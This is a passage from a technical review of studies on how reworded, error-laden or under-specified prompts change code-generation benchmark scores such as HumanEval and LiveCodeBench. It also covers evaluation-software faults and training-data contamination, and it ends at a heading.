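ReCode's largest drops came from edits to partially written solutions, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to changes in code syntax. For CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, nearly all of the drop comes from inserting dead code, such as a loop that never runs. The model solved 90 problems with the unedited partial code, but there were only 26 that it solved in every version with dead code. The other five syntax edits, which include renaming variables and rewriting `for` loops as `while` loops, each caused a drop of between 2% and 14%.

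Dead code is also unusual at the point where a programmer stops typing. In one failed case, the inserted loop came at the end of the prompt and contained a `return` statement, and the model added only an empty line. It may have treated the function as complete.

### Errors that programmers recognise

Chen, Li and colleagues limited their prompt changes to the 18 kinds that most of their survey respondents considered realistic, plus three combinations of them, such as a missing letter together with a typing error. They tested six open models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters: InCoder, Code Llama, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder and WizardCoder. Each model wrote 15 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and the score was ordinary pass@1, so the drops are averages, not worst cases.

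Their opening example is HumanEval/16, where the task is to count the different characters in a string, treating a capital and its small letter as the same character. StarCoder solved this with `len(set(string.lower()))`. The altered prompt differed only in a repeated word, "does it it consist of", but StarCoder answered it with `len(set(string))`, which counts capital and small letters separately. For `'xyzXYZ'`, one of the examples in the prompt, this returns 6 instead of the correct 3.

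This failure is striking but not typical. Across all of HumanEval, repeating short words left StarCoder's score unchanged at 33.9%.

The overall decrease was small too. Across the six models, the mean score fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval (about 3% of the original score) and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP (about 2%). The abstract gives an average decrease of 4.8% to 6.1%, but those figures apply only to turning a statement into a question, with 4.8% on HumanEval and 6.1% on MBPP. The largest decrease, 21.2%, was also for questions, where InCoder's MBPP score fell by about 4 points, from 19.7% to 15.6%. On HumanEval, WizardCoder did no worse with questions than with statements (44.0% against 43.9%).

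ReCode and this study share several kinds of change, so their HumanEval results can stand side by side:

| Change | CodeGen-16B-mono, Wang and colleagues | Average of six models, Chen, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 42% | 1% |
| Typing errors | 38% | 5% |
| Synonyms | 34% | 2% |
| Swapped letters | 32% | 3% |
| Paraphrase | 20% | 6% |

(The synonym average printed in the 2024 paper is a misprint. The 2% here comes from the six models' own scores.)

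ReCode and the later study rank the five changes in almost opposite order, with paraphrasing doing the least harm in ReCode and the most in the later study. One reason is that ReCode tested only one paraphrase of each problem, produced by back-translation, but tested five versions of every other change and required the model to pass all five. If a model has an independent 10% chance of failing each of five versions, its score drops by 41%, which is about the drop ReCode reports for random capitals.

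The prompts also differed. Chen, Li and colleagues corrected unnatural synonyms by hand, while some of ReCode's 34% probably comes from substitutions such as "chain" for "string", which would mislead a person too. The models differed as well, so the table can't show how much of each gap comes from the scoring.

### Java, C++ and JavaScript

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, applied ReCode's changes to HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. They tested two InCoder and two CodeGen models with 1 to 6 billion parameters. In one JavaScript problem, the larger CodeGen model wrote Euclid's algorithm when the function name was spelled correctly, but when a single letter was wrong (`grewtestCommonDivisor`), it wrote a loop that keeps subtracting one number from the other and then returns the wrong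 value.

They scored each kind of change in two ways. When a problem counted as solved only if the model passed all five versions, docstring changes lowered scores by 43% to 90%, averaged over the ten kinds. When three passes out of five were enough, the results ranged from a 35% drop to a 7% gain. For the larger CodeGen model in C++, the drop was 44% under the first rule and 7% under the second.

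Randomness in the models' answers probably accounts for much of the stricter figure. The paper describes the decoding as greedy in one place and gives a temperature of 0.2 in another. The past-tense change can show which was used, because it has no random element, so all five versions of a prompt are identical. Under greedy decoding, a model would write the same program five times, and requiring all five to pass would make no difference. Yet the past tense lowered scores by 30% to 100%, whereas in ReCode its effect on the same four models in Python ranged from a 6% gain to a 12% drop. Most likely, the models made five random attempts at the same prompt and often failed at least one.

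The original scores were also very low. The smallest model solved about 2% of the Java problems, or roughly four, so a 100% drop means it lost those four.

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in Java and least robust in C++. In their docstring results, however, all four models lost the smallest share of their score in C++. The ranking is based mainly on edits to partial code, so it is not a sound basis for expecting reworded descriptions to lower scores more in one language than in another.

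### Tone and personality

Programmers also write differently when they are tired or annoyed. Ma, Yang and colleagues (*Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, 2025) had a DeepSeek model rewrite HumanEval's descriptions in eight emotional states, including focused, anxious and frustrated. Their instructions to the model also included a personality profile, such as that of a cautious engineer who favours words like "ensure" and "stable", or of a beginner looking for guidance. Function signatures, types and imports stayed the same.

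Each problem was rewritten 30 times at each of three strengths, from light changes of vocabulary to a thorough change of style, for a total of 14,760 prompts. Fourteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters generated 16 programs for each prompt.

On average, a problem's pass rate changed by 7.8 percentage points after light rewriting, 8.2 after moderate rewriting and 7.8 after heavy rewriting. These are absolute changes, so they include gains and losses that cancel out in the HumanEval score.

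Chance also contributes. When a model solves a problem half the time, a pass rate based on 16 programs is off by about 10 points on average. Pass rates vary less on the many problems that are much easier or harder, so chance may not explain all 8 points. But heavy rewriting had no more effect than light rewriting, so it is hard to attribute the changes to tone. A comparison with repeated runs of the original prompt would have helped show how much of the change was due to chance.

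Ma and colleagues also conclude that a model's stability is largely independent of its performance and that small models can be the most stable. They base this on a score called AUC-E. For each strength of rewriting *d*, they calculate the elasticity *E*(*d*), which is 1 minus the average change in correctness, with each program weighted by the probability the model gave it. They then combine the three values:

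$$\text{AUC-E} = \frac{E(0.1) + 4E(0.2) + E(0.3)}{9}$$

The stability score is described as ranging from 0 to 1, but its weights add up to only 6/9, so a perfectly stable model would score 0.67. The smallest model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.646, close to that maximum. It also had a low pass rate, so its stability may come mainly from consistent failure.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest pass rate of the 14 models, 82%, but one of the lowest stability scores, 0.403. Its weighted correctness changed by an average of 34 to 42 points per problem, far more than for most of the other models. An evaluator should read the raw replies before attributing a change that large to the tone of the prompts. Unfamiliar wording might have led the model to write worse code, but the model might also have replied in a form that the software handled badly.

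### Newer and larger models

Almost all of these coding results come from open models that are small and old by current standards. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 along with six open models. Both have newer successors, but they are far stronger than anything in ReCode. The results below are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science, logic and mathematics, so they concern reworded questions and not reworded programming tasks. Each figure is the drop, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in its group:

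| Model | Paraphrases | Typing, spacing and other word-level errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-32b | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Typing errors still hurt the strongest models, but paraphrases had little effect on most of them, including an open model with only 8 billion parameters. A model therefore doesn't have to be very large to handle paraphrases well.

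However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its standardised language may have made the questions easier. Rewordings by people could reduce scores more. The same doubt applies to any study that uses one language model to write variants for another.

GPT-5 is the exception, dropping 5.7 points on paraphrases. It ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues describe its results as a lower bound on its performance under altered prompts. *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation of models on coding tasks, offers some evidence that more reasoning would help. With reasoning on, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than 3% on average when the researchers altered the prompts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which ran without reasoning, lost more than 20%.

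But *TREAT* altered the code given to the models, sometimes by adding misleading comments, and did not reword task descriptions. A model that reasons step by step can check a comment against the code beside it, but when a docstring is the only statement of the task, the model may have only the examples to check it against. The study also compared different models, so they differed in more than reasoning.

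*Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (2026) tested two new wordings of a request for a program that redraws a chart from an image. Claude Sonnet 4's three quality scores each changed by at most 0.2 points, and those of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model changed by at most 0.3. The image specifies nearly everything the program has to do. The request is the same for every chart, so rewording it is closer to editing a template than to rewording a HumanEval docstring.

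### How large the effect usually is

For models from 2022 and 2023, a single paraphrase typically lowered the score by 2% to 6% of its original value. Back-translation lowered HumanEval scores more, by 15% on average over ReCode's nine models and by up to 22% for a single model. Realistic typing and spacing errors had about the same effect as a paraphrase, and synonyms or a change of tense usually had a smaller effect. Switching a function name between naming styles lowered scores by around 3% on HumanEval and 1% on MBPP, averaged over the same nine models. For a model that solves a third of HumanEval, a 6% drop is about 2 points, or three problems.

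The drops of 40% and more come mostly from scoring rules that require success on every version of a problem, from heavy corruption of the text, or from both. These results are useful for finding weak spots, and a developer whose product receives thousands of differently worded requests may well care about the worst case. But they are poor estimates of how much different wording would change a benchmark's published score.

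The evidence suggests that careful paraphrasing has a smaller effect on newer models' scores, often under 1 point, although the result for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning is a reason not to assume this of every model. Heavy typing errors can still lower scores by 6 to 9 points. These figures come from multiple-choice questions. Code could be less sensitive to wording because a signature and examples repeat part of the task, or more sensitive because one misread condition fails the whole problem. Akli and colleagues test newer models on programming tasks by comparing HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, and they also test what happens when the new wording leaves something out.

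## Leaving out details: HumanEval compared with LiveCodeBench

The task in HumanEval/16 is to count the distinct characters in a string "regardless of case", so a program that counts `x` and `X` separately is wrong. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) gave models a version without that phrase and without the examples. The same program is a reasonable answer to the shortened prompt, but it still fails because the tests count `x` and `X` as one character.

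Such a prompt is under-specified, like the shortened version of HumanEval/5. Unlike a true paraphrase, it allows programs that the tests reject, so a model that fails the tests may still have followed the prompt perfectly.

The harm from deleting a detail depends on which detail it is. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks for AI agents, ran agents on each shortened task several times, and sorted the deletions by the results. Some were benign, because the agents always worked out the missing detail. Others made the agents fail on some or all attempts. A few turned the task into a different one. For example, a request to find all users between 18 and 34 becomes a complete request to find all users if the age range is deleted, and an agent that carries it out correctly still fails the original checks.

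### Three kinds of change, ten models

Akli and colleagues compared deletion with two other kinds of change on HumanEval's 164 problems and 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini wrote 3,651 altered prompts, up to three per problem:

- In one version it removed a single requirement, such as a limit on a value, an ordering rule or the treatment of an edge case.
- In another it used vaguer words and less informative names.
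- In the last it added formatting noise, such as typing errors and missing punctuation.

The deletions were the least reliable of the three. The judge model judged that 89% of them on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench removed exactly one requirement and changed nothing else.

Eight open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, together with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote one program per prompt under greedy decoding. The table gives the changes in pass@1, in percentage points:

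| Benchmark and change | Average of ten models | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, requirement removed | −11.8 | −9.7 | −9.7 |
| HumanEval, vaguer wording | −7.1 | −7.3 | −6.7 |
| HumanEval, formatting noise | −1.1 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, requirement removed | −0.9 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, formatting noise | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

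(Akli and colleagues give the average for formatting noise on HumanEval as −1.5, but the pass rates they list for the ten models average −1.1.)

Every model lost at least 7.9 percentage points on HumanEval when a requirement was missing, and neither larger size nor reasoning did much to reduce the loss. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 16 fewer problems. On LiveCodeBench the average change is close to zero, but GPT-5-mini's loss is probably real. It failed 105 problems it had previously solved and solved 65 it had previously failed, and the probability of a split at least this uneven occurring by chance is about 0.003.

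### Vaguer wording or a new name

Akli and colleagues also scored the set of vaguer prompts that kept the original function names. The change from the original prompts to this set shows the effect of the wording, and the further change to the full set shows the effect of the names. These are the results on HumanEval, in percentage points:

| Model | New wording | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −4.3 | −2.4 |
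| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −3.1 | −9.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | −2.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Codestral-22B | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| StarCoder2-15B | −11.0 | −0.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | −9.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −5.4 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.6 | −7.3 |

The row for DeepSeek-Coder-33B differs from the paper, which mistakenly lists −3.7 for wording and +1.2 for names. The model scored 72.0% originally, 73.2% with new wording, and 68.3% with both new wording and new names, so the correct changes are +1.2 for wording and −4.9 for names.

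Changing the wording lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and changing the names lowered them by 3.2. Akli and colleagues conclude that names affect small models most, and suspect that these models use the signature to recall memorised solutions. But this pattern holds for only two of the three small models, and one of the largest effects of names is in Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 158 problems with the new descriptions but only 146 once the names had changed too. In ReCode, replacing function names with synonyms did not lower CodeGen-16B-mono's score, probably because the synonyms were as informative as the originals, whereas Akli and colleagues asked for less informative names.

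Some of the drop in scores may also come from the evaluation software, which Akli and colleagues say they left unchanged. Many renamed problems still passed, so the software must have matched the new names somehow, but it may have missed a few. With vaguer prompts, GPT-5-mini solved 12 fewer HumanEval problems, and 10 fewer of its programs ran without an error. Misread descriptions usually lead to wrong answers rather than crashes, so the programs that crashed would be worth checking for mismatched names.

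### Redundancy in LiveCodeBench prompts

Akli and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to redundancy. LiveCodeBench's fuller prompts repeat much of their information, so if a detail is missing from one part, the model can often find it in another.

For example, one problem asks for the smallest sum of *n* distinct positive numbers in which no two add up to *k*, and the altered prompt leaves out the words "distinct positive". Taken literally, the altered problem has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily small. But the sample answer of 18 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, and a model could infer both missing words from it.

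As further support, Akli and colleagues measured attention weights, which describe how strongly a model draws on each part of its input at a given step. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention fell on the description, while on LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the input format and samples.

This is weak evidence that the models use the samples to fill gaps. The measurement covers only the last layer at the last token, and by then earlier layers have combined information from different parts of the prompt. It also uses the original prompts, so it can't show whether models rely more on the samples when a detail is missing. A more direct test would remove a requirement from a LiveCodeBench description and then remove the samples and constraints that repeat it. If redundancy protects the score, most of the drop in score should come at the second step.

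### Gains, losses and the base score

Akli and colleagues also counted flips. On HumanEval, the models gained on average 0.20 problems for each one they lost when a requirement was missing, and 0.40 when the wording was vaguer. On LiveCodeBench the ratios were 0.89 and 0.99. (Their table of flips has a row for GPT-4o-mini, which is not one of the ten models. The numbers in it match GPT-5-mini's pass rates, so the label is almost certainly a mistake.)

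They conclude that on LiveCodeBench the changes help about as often as they harm, and that the two effects cancel out. But the near balance owes a lot to the base scores. The ten models solved 73% of HumanEval on average and 24% of LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval there were nearly three solved problems for every failed one, and on LiveCodeBench about three failed problems for every solved one, so there were far more chances to gain. Dividing the flips by the number of problems that could flip gives a different picture:

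| Change | Share of solved problems lost | Share of failed problems gained |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, requirement removed | 20% | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench, requirement removed | 15% | 4% |
| HumanEval, vaguer wording | 16% | 18% |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | 17% | 5% |

With vague wording, models lost about the same share of their solved problems on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. The share should have been smaller on LiveCodeBench if its extra information made up for the vague wording.

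The figures for removed requirements fit the redundancy account better, except for the two strongest models. GPT-5-mini failed 11% of the HumanEval problems it had previously solved and 19% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 12% and 13%, respectively.

Many of the LiveCodeBench flips probably had little to do with the missing requirement. The totals that Akli and colleagues report for all their flips leave 338 losses that seem to come from formatting noise, or 13% of the solved problems. On average, removing a requirement from a LiveCodeBench prompt therefore did only slightly more damage than adding some typing errors. We would expect this if the prompts are redundant. It also suggests that the models only narrowly solved many of these harder problems, so almost any change could alter the result.

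### A deletion that led to correct code

One LiveCodeBench problem describes cities connected by roads, with only one route between any two cities, and asks for the shortest trip that visits every city. A traveller must use every road twice, except for those on the route between the first and last city, which are used once. The trip is therefore shortest when that route is as long as possible. The answer is twice the total length of all the roads, minus the length of the longest route.

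With the original prompt, the model's program subtracted the longest single road instead. In the sample, the roads add up to 9, the longest route is 7 and the longest road is 4. The right answer is 18 − 7 = 11, but the program returned 18 − 4 = 14. When the prompt left out the line `1 <= C_i <= 10^9`, which gives the permitted road lengths, the model's program searched for the longest route and passed.

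Akli and colleagues suggest that the limit, along with a warning about overflow in the sample, led the model to a shortcut that they say works only when all roads meet in one city. The program did change, but this explanation is doubtful because the shortcut fails even in that case if there are more than two cities. The longest route then uses two roads. The case also fits poorly with the redundancy account, since the original prompt contained a sample that the wrong program failed.

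They sorted other gains by hand in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 54 problems when a requirement was missing. They judged that the deleted line had led the model to expect the wrong input format in 21 of these and had suggested a wrong algorithm in 19. They also examined 52 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained when the wording was vaguer, and most often credited new variable names or more general terms. In one problem about exchanging currencies, "currency" became "resource", and the model switched from working backwards through the countries to correctly working forwards.

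These explanations came after the results, and Akli and colleagues call them hypotheses. Their main evidence that the original prompts contain misleading cues is that some problems improved in several models. After vaguer wording, 69 problems improved in at least two models, and after a deletion 27 did. But this overlap is close to what chance would produce. The ten models had 411 gains after vaguer wording and 294 after a deletion. If those gains had fallen at random on the 1,055 problems, about 58 and 31 problems would have improved in two or more models. The best sign of a shared cause is that 15 problems improved in three or more models after vaguer wording, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Problems of middling difficulty could account for some of that difference.

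### Other differences between the benchmarks

LiveCodeBench may also have been stable because some of the deleted details mattered little. For example, Python's whole numbers have no maximum size, so deleting the limit on road lengths hardly affects which programs are correct. Limits do sometimes matter, because programmers use them to work out how fast a program has to be. Of the deletions that helped Claude Sonnet 4, two thirds removed a range of values or a limit on size. If such limits were also common among the other LiveCodeBench deletions, many of those deletions would have done little harm even without redundancy. In HumanEval/5, by contrast, the deletion removed the rule for where the new numbers go.

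The two benchmarks also differ in contamination, which could make a model either less or more sensitive to missing details. A model that has memorised a HumanEval solution might solve the problem without the missing detail, or it might fail because it can reproduce the solution only when given the original wording.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, reran the deletions with three other models. They limited LiveCodeBench to 182 problems published after 1 January 2025, when the models' training data ended, and used the stricter tests of HumanEval+. These are the scores before and after the deletion, with one program per problem:

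| Model | HumanEval+ | Relative drop | LiveCodeBench | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% to 87.9% | 5% | 30.8% to 28.5% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.1% to 71.4% | 15% | 28.1% to 25.2% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% to 61.2% | 10% | 37.0% to 34.4% | 7% |

All three models lost fewer percentage points on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, but the losses are similar relative to the original scores. Each LiveCodeBench drop is only four or five problems, which is too uncertain to show which benchmark is more sensitive. Still, the results suggest that much of the apparent gap comes from measuring drops in points on benchmarks with very different base scores.

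### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory descriptions

Larbi and colleagues made more drastic changes, using GPT-4 to write three faulty versions of each HumanEval and MBPP description. The incomplete version lacks an essential detail, the ambiguous one has several possible meanings, and the contradictory one contains conflicting demands. Five researchers reviewed every version, judged that 93% had the intended fault, and corrected the rest. Seven models then wrote programs from the faulty descriptions: GPT-4 and two sizes each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5.

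| Description | HumanEval, average change | HumanEval, GPT-4 score | MBPP, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 73.8% | – |
| Incomplete | −22 points | 45.1% | −18 points |
| Ambiguous | −27 points | 34.8% | −17 points |
| Contradictory | −61 points | 6.7% | −25 points |

Larbi and colleagues sum up the effect as a drop of 20 to 40 points, which understates their results. On HumanEval, contradictory descriptions lowered the models' scores by 33.5 to 77.5 points.

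Those drops do not show a loss of coding ability. HumanEval/23 asks for the length of a string, and its contradictory version asks for the length "in string format". Given a three-character string, a model that follows this instruction returns `'3'` and fails, because the tests expect the number 3. It can pass only by ignoring part of the prompt.

The incomplete versions lowered scores more than the deletions of Akli and colleagues did, even for the same models. The four CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models in both studies lost an average of 20 points on HumanEval with the incomplete versions from the earlier study and 11 with the later deletions. Some of the incomplete versions also removed the examples and the signature, so the larger drop supports the idea that repeated information keeps scores from falling as far when details are removed. Both averages are for HumanEval, so the difficulty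 of the benchmark can't explain the difference. But without the signature, a model may also give the function the wrong name, which would lower its score for another reason.

MBPP's short descriptions repeat little information, so even stronger models can't recover a requirement once it is removed. In one case, a request to get the *n* smallest items from a dataset became "get items from a dataset". Richter and Papadakis gave the incomplete versions of 378 MBPP problems to their three models, which are all newer than the ones Larbi and colleagues used. Scores fell by 41 to 44 points, to between 33% and 39%.

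#### Do models notice the gap?

A programmer who received such a request could ask a question. Larbi and colleagues tested whether models can tell clear descriptions from faulty ones, and scored them with a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The best models, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5, scored only about 0.45 to 0.47.

Richter and Papadakis found that running a prompt several times and checking whether the programs behave differently often fails to reveal a missing detail, because a model may misinterpret the prompt the same way each time. They sampled ten programs per problem and counted the problems where all ten behaved the same way and all failed. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of such problems rose from 3% to 11% on HumanEval+ when a requirement was missing, and from 11% to 32% on MBPP when descriptions were incomplete. On LiveCodeBench, it stayed at about 32%.

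They also let GPT-4.1-mini ask for clarification whenever its programs were inconsistent with each other. Another language model, which had been given the intended task, played the user. On HumanEval+, this raised the score from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% for the complete prompts. Most of the original drop was therefore due to missing information, unless the simulated user revealed more than the deleted detail.

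### How much detail a prompt needs

*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) varied the amount of detail in smaller steps. It used 41 prompts for each HumanEval problem, ranging from a bare signature, with no description or examples, to a full step-by-step description. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28.0% of the problems from the signature alone. With summaries of up to 50 words it solved 79.9%, with up to 100 words 86.0%, and with up to 200 words 92.1%. With the full description the score fell to 86.0%, about the same as the 86.6% for the original prompts.

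Which details remained mattered as much as the length of the description. When Zi and colleagues randomly removed a fifth of the paragraphs from the full descriptions, the score was 74.7%, lower than with a 50-word summary. Random deletion may remove the main point, which a summary keeps.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) reports a small test of a prompt made as short as possible without losing any necessary detail. On three olympiad problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 with this prompt and 40.4 with a formal statement. The difference is weak evidence that the formal statement works better, because there were only nine runs per prompt and a few outliers affected many of the averages.

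More detail can also make a task easier by giving away the method. In the study by Zi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote the full descriptions from the reference solutions, so the descriptions explain how to solve a problem as well as what the program should do. On ParEval's parallel-programming tasks, these descriptions raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score from 66.7% to 96.7%. The researchers had also rewritten 19 of the 60 descriptions until the same model could solve the tasks with them.

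Newer benchmarks can leave out details too. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, classifies 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task prompts as under-specified. In each case, the audit's extra tests checked for something that the prompt did not state and that most of the models with passing solutions had left out. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines tasks whose tests call functions by names the agent cannot know. On 68 such tasks from SWE-bench Pro, GPT 5.6 Luna's score rose from 55.9% to 73.5% when the prompt included the functions' names, locations and signatures. The names alone didn't help, and adding descriptions of what the code should do reduced the score to 57.4%. Each result comes from a single run, so the order of the last two prompts could be due to chance.

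## Finding out why a score fell

A model may score lower on altered prompts for at least five reasons. It may have memorised the original problem and failed to recognise it in the new wording. The new prompt may leave out information, or it may be harder to understand. The evaluation software may have mishandled the model's programs. The fall may also be noise. The cause matters because memorisation would make the original score too high, while a software fault would make the new one too low.

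| Cause | Pattern to expect | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised original | After a change to the task, wrong programs still solve the old task | Change the task slightly and run the failed programs on the old tests |
| Lost information | Wrong programs fit the new prompt, and several models make the same choice | Restore the missing detail but keep the rest of the new wording |
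| Harder text | Problems that the model can't have seen lose as much | Reword newly written problems in the same way |
| Software fault | Crashes, undefined names, or no passes from any model on certain problems | Run the reference solutions through the same steps |
| Noise | Gains are about as common as losses | Run the original prompt again and count the flips |

The checks in the last two rows are a sensible place to start because they need no new prompts. The same result can have more than one possible cause. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, added "avoid the empty string" to a HumanEval description, and the number of correct programs rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. They describe the change as a slight adjustment that keeps the meaning, but the phrase also gives the model a detail it might otherwise miss. The rise could also be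 noise, since a difference this large between two sets of ten would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

A control group helps separate the effect of a particular style from the effect of rewriting itself. In a pilot study reported in *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-Based Code Generation* (2023), Ji, Ma and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make problems shorter, longer or more formal, and to rephrase a control group with no instruction about length or formality. The pass rate changed by less than one percentage point in every group, and not at all in the control.

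Memorisation and harder text are the most difficult causes to tell apart, because both can make a model fail on unfamiliar wording. But harder text should also lower scores on new problems. Suppose a rewording lowers a model's score by 8 points on HumanEval and by 7 points on newly written problems of similar difficulty. Memorisation could then explain about 1 point of the HumanEval drop. If the score on the new problems instead falls by only 1 point, memorisation is a good candidate for the other 7.

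### A drop that the software probably caused

*The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,566 prompts from nine code-generation benchmarks and found at least one fault in 82% of them, such as a spelling mistake, an unclear sentence or a misleading function name. The researchers corrected HumanEval and its Java version by hand and gave five models the original and corrected prompts. In Java, the corrections lowered GPT-3.5's pass@1 from 87.6% to 71.3%. This is surprising, since better prompts should not make a model perform worse.

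One kind of correction, needed in six Java problems, replaced function names that did not match the task. Each of the five models wrote 20 programs per corrected problem, and none of the 600 passed. With the original names, the models' pass@10 on the same problems ranged from 64% to 100%.

Noise can't produce such a result. Missing information is unlikely, because the new names were meant to describe the tasks better. If the models had memorised the problems, some models would probably have depended on the old names more than others, and a few programs would still have passed. A software fault is the best explanation. The tests probably still called the functions by their old names, so every correct program failed. Running the reference solutions under the new names would confirm this.

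Another correction made the style of 67 Java prompts consistent. With the new style, pass@10 for the five models fell from 75–96% to 49–56%. Strong and weak models rarely score about the same unless something makes the remaining problems impossible to pass. The two corrections together reduced the number of problems GPT-3.5 passed by about 32, which accounts for its whole drop of about 31 in pass@10 on the fully corrected set.

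In Python, the corrections raised GPT-3.5's pass@1 from 24.9% to 27.5%, and Siddiq and colleagues conclude that better prompts can help. But Liu and colleagues measured 73.2% for ChatGPT on the same benchmark, and a model that solves 88% of the problems in Java should solve more than 25% in Python. The software probably lost many correct Python programs, so the gain may mean only that it handled the replies to the corrected prompts better.

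### How test problems reach the training data

OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems by hand so that models would not have seen them, but publishing them ended that protection. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched public GitHub repositories for each prompt and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99.

Besides being copied directly into training data, test problems can leak through synthetic data, which developers generate with another language model that may reproduce them. Matton and colleagues added one such dataset, evol-instruct, to the training of Cohere's Command R. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on LBPP, a set of 161 newly written problems in a similar style, did not change. Leaked problems may explain the difference. But LBPP includes only problems that a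 strong model had failed, so the synthetic data may instead have taught Command R to solve easy problems.

The third route is choosing between versions of a model. If developers always keep the version with the highest HumanEval score, the released model may be unusually well suited to HumanEval even if its training data contains none of the problems.

#### Searching a training set

Researchers with access to the training data can search it for copies of test problems. They usually look for n-gram overlap, a shared run of *n* words or word pieces. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. This kind of matching is fast but misses copies with a few changed words. Embedding similarity finds more of these copies but also flags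 different problems that resemble each other. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings to find the closest candidates and had GPT-4 judge whether each was a rephrased test problem.

*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searched the training data for the reference solutions instead of the prompts. It slid a window over the training files and kept the 500 passages most similar to each solution. A plagiarism detector then compared the structure of those passages with the solution's, ignoring variable names. The paper counted a solution as seen if its text or structure matched a passage perfectly.

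| Study | Data searched | Share of HumanEval found |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | GitHub part of the Pile | 12.2% |
| Riddell and colleagues | Python files from the Stack | 18.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 GB of the Stack | 18.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 GB of RedPajama | 8.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset | 12.8% |

These figures could be too low, because both teams searched only part of the large collections, or too high, because short functions often look alike. For one MBPP problem, the plagiarism detector gave a perfect score to a function that counts values of zero or less, although the reference solution counts values of zero or more. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) used a stricter count and found only 3 leaked HumanEval problems (1.8%).

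#### Do seen problems have higher scores?

Riddell and colleagues also found that StarCoderBase-15.5B, which was trained on the Stack, solved 64.5% of the 31 HumanEval problems whose solutions were in that data and 22.6% of the rest. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because easy problems have short, common solutions, which are more likely both to appear in the training data and to be within the model's ability.

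A second model can serve as a control for difficulty. On MBPP, StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 problems whose solutions were in its training data, the Stack, and 33.8% of the others. CodeGen-NL-16B, which was not trained on the Stack, solved 11.5% of those 104 problems and 19.6% of MBPP overall. The 104 problems were therefore not easier in general, so exposure probably helped StarCoderBase. This control doesn't work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile, CodeGen-NL's training data, were also in the Stack.

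The same control is useful when researchers divide problems by date. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) reports that o3-mini did worse on programs from after October 2023, when its training data ended. Difficulty explains this drop better than contamination of the older programs does. Three models whose training data covered the whole period also did worse on the newer programs, whose execution paths were longer on average (289 statements against 220).

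### Signs of memorisation in the output

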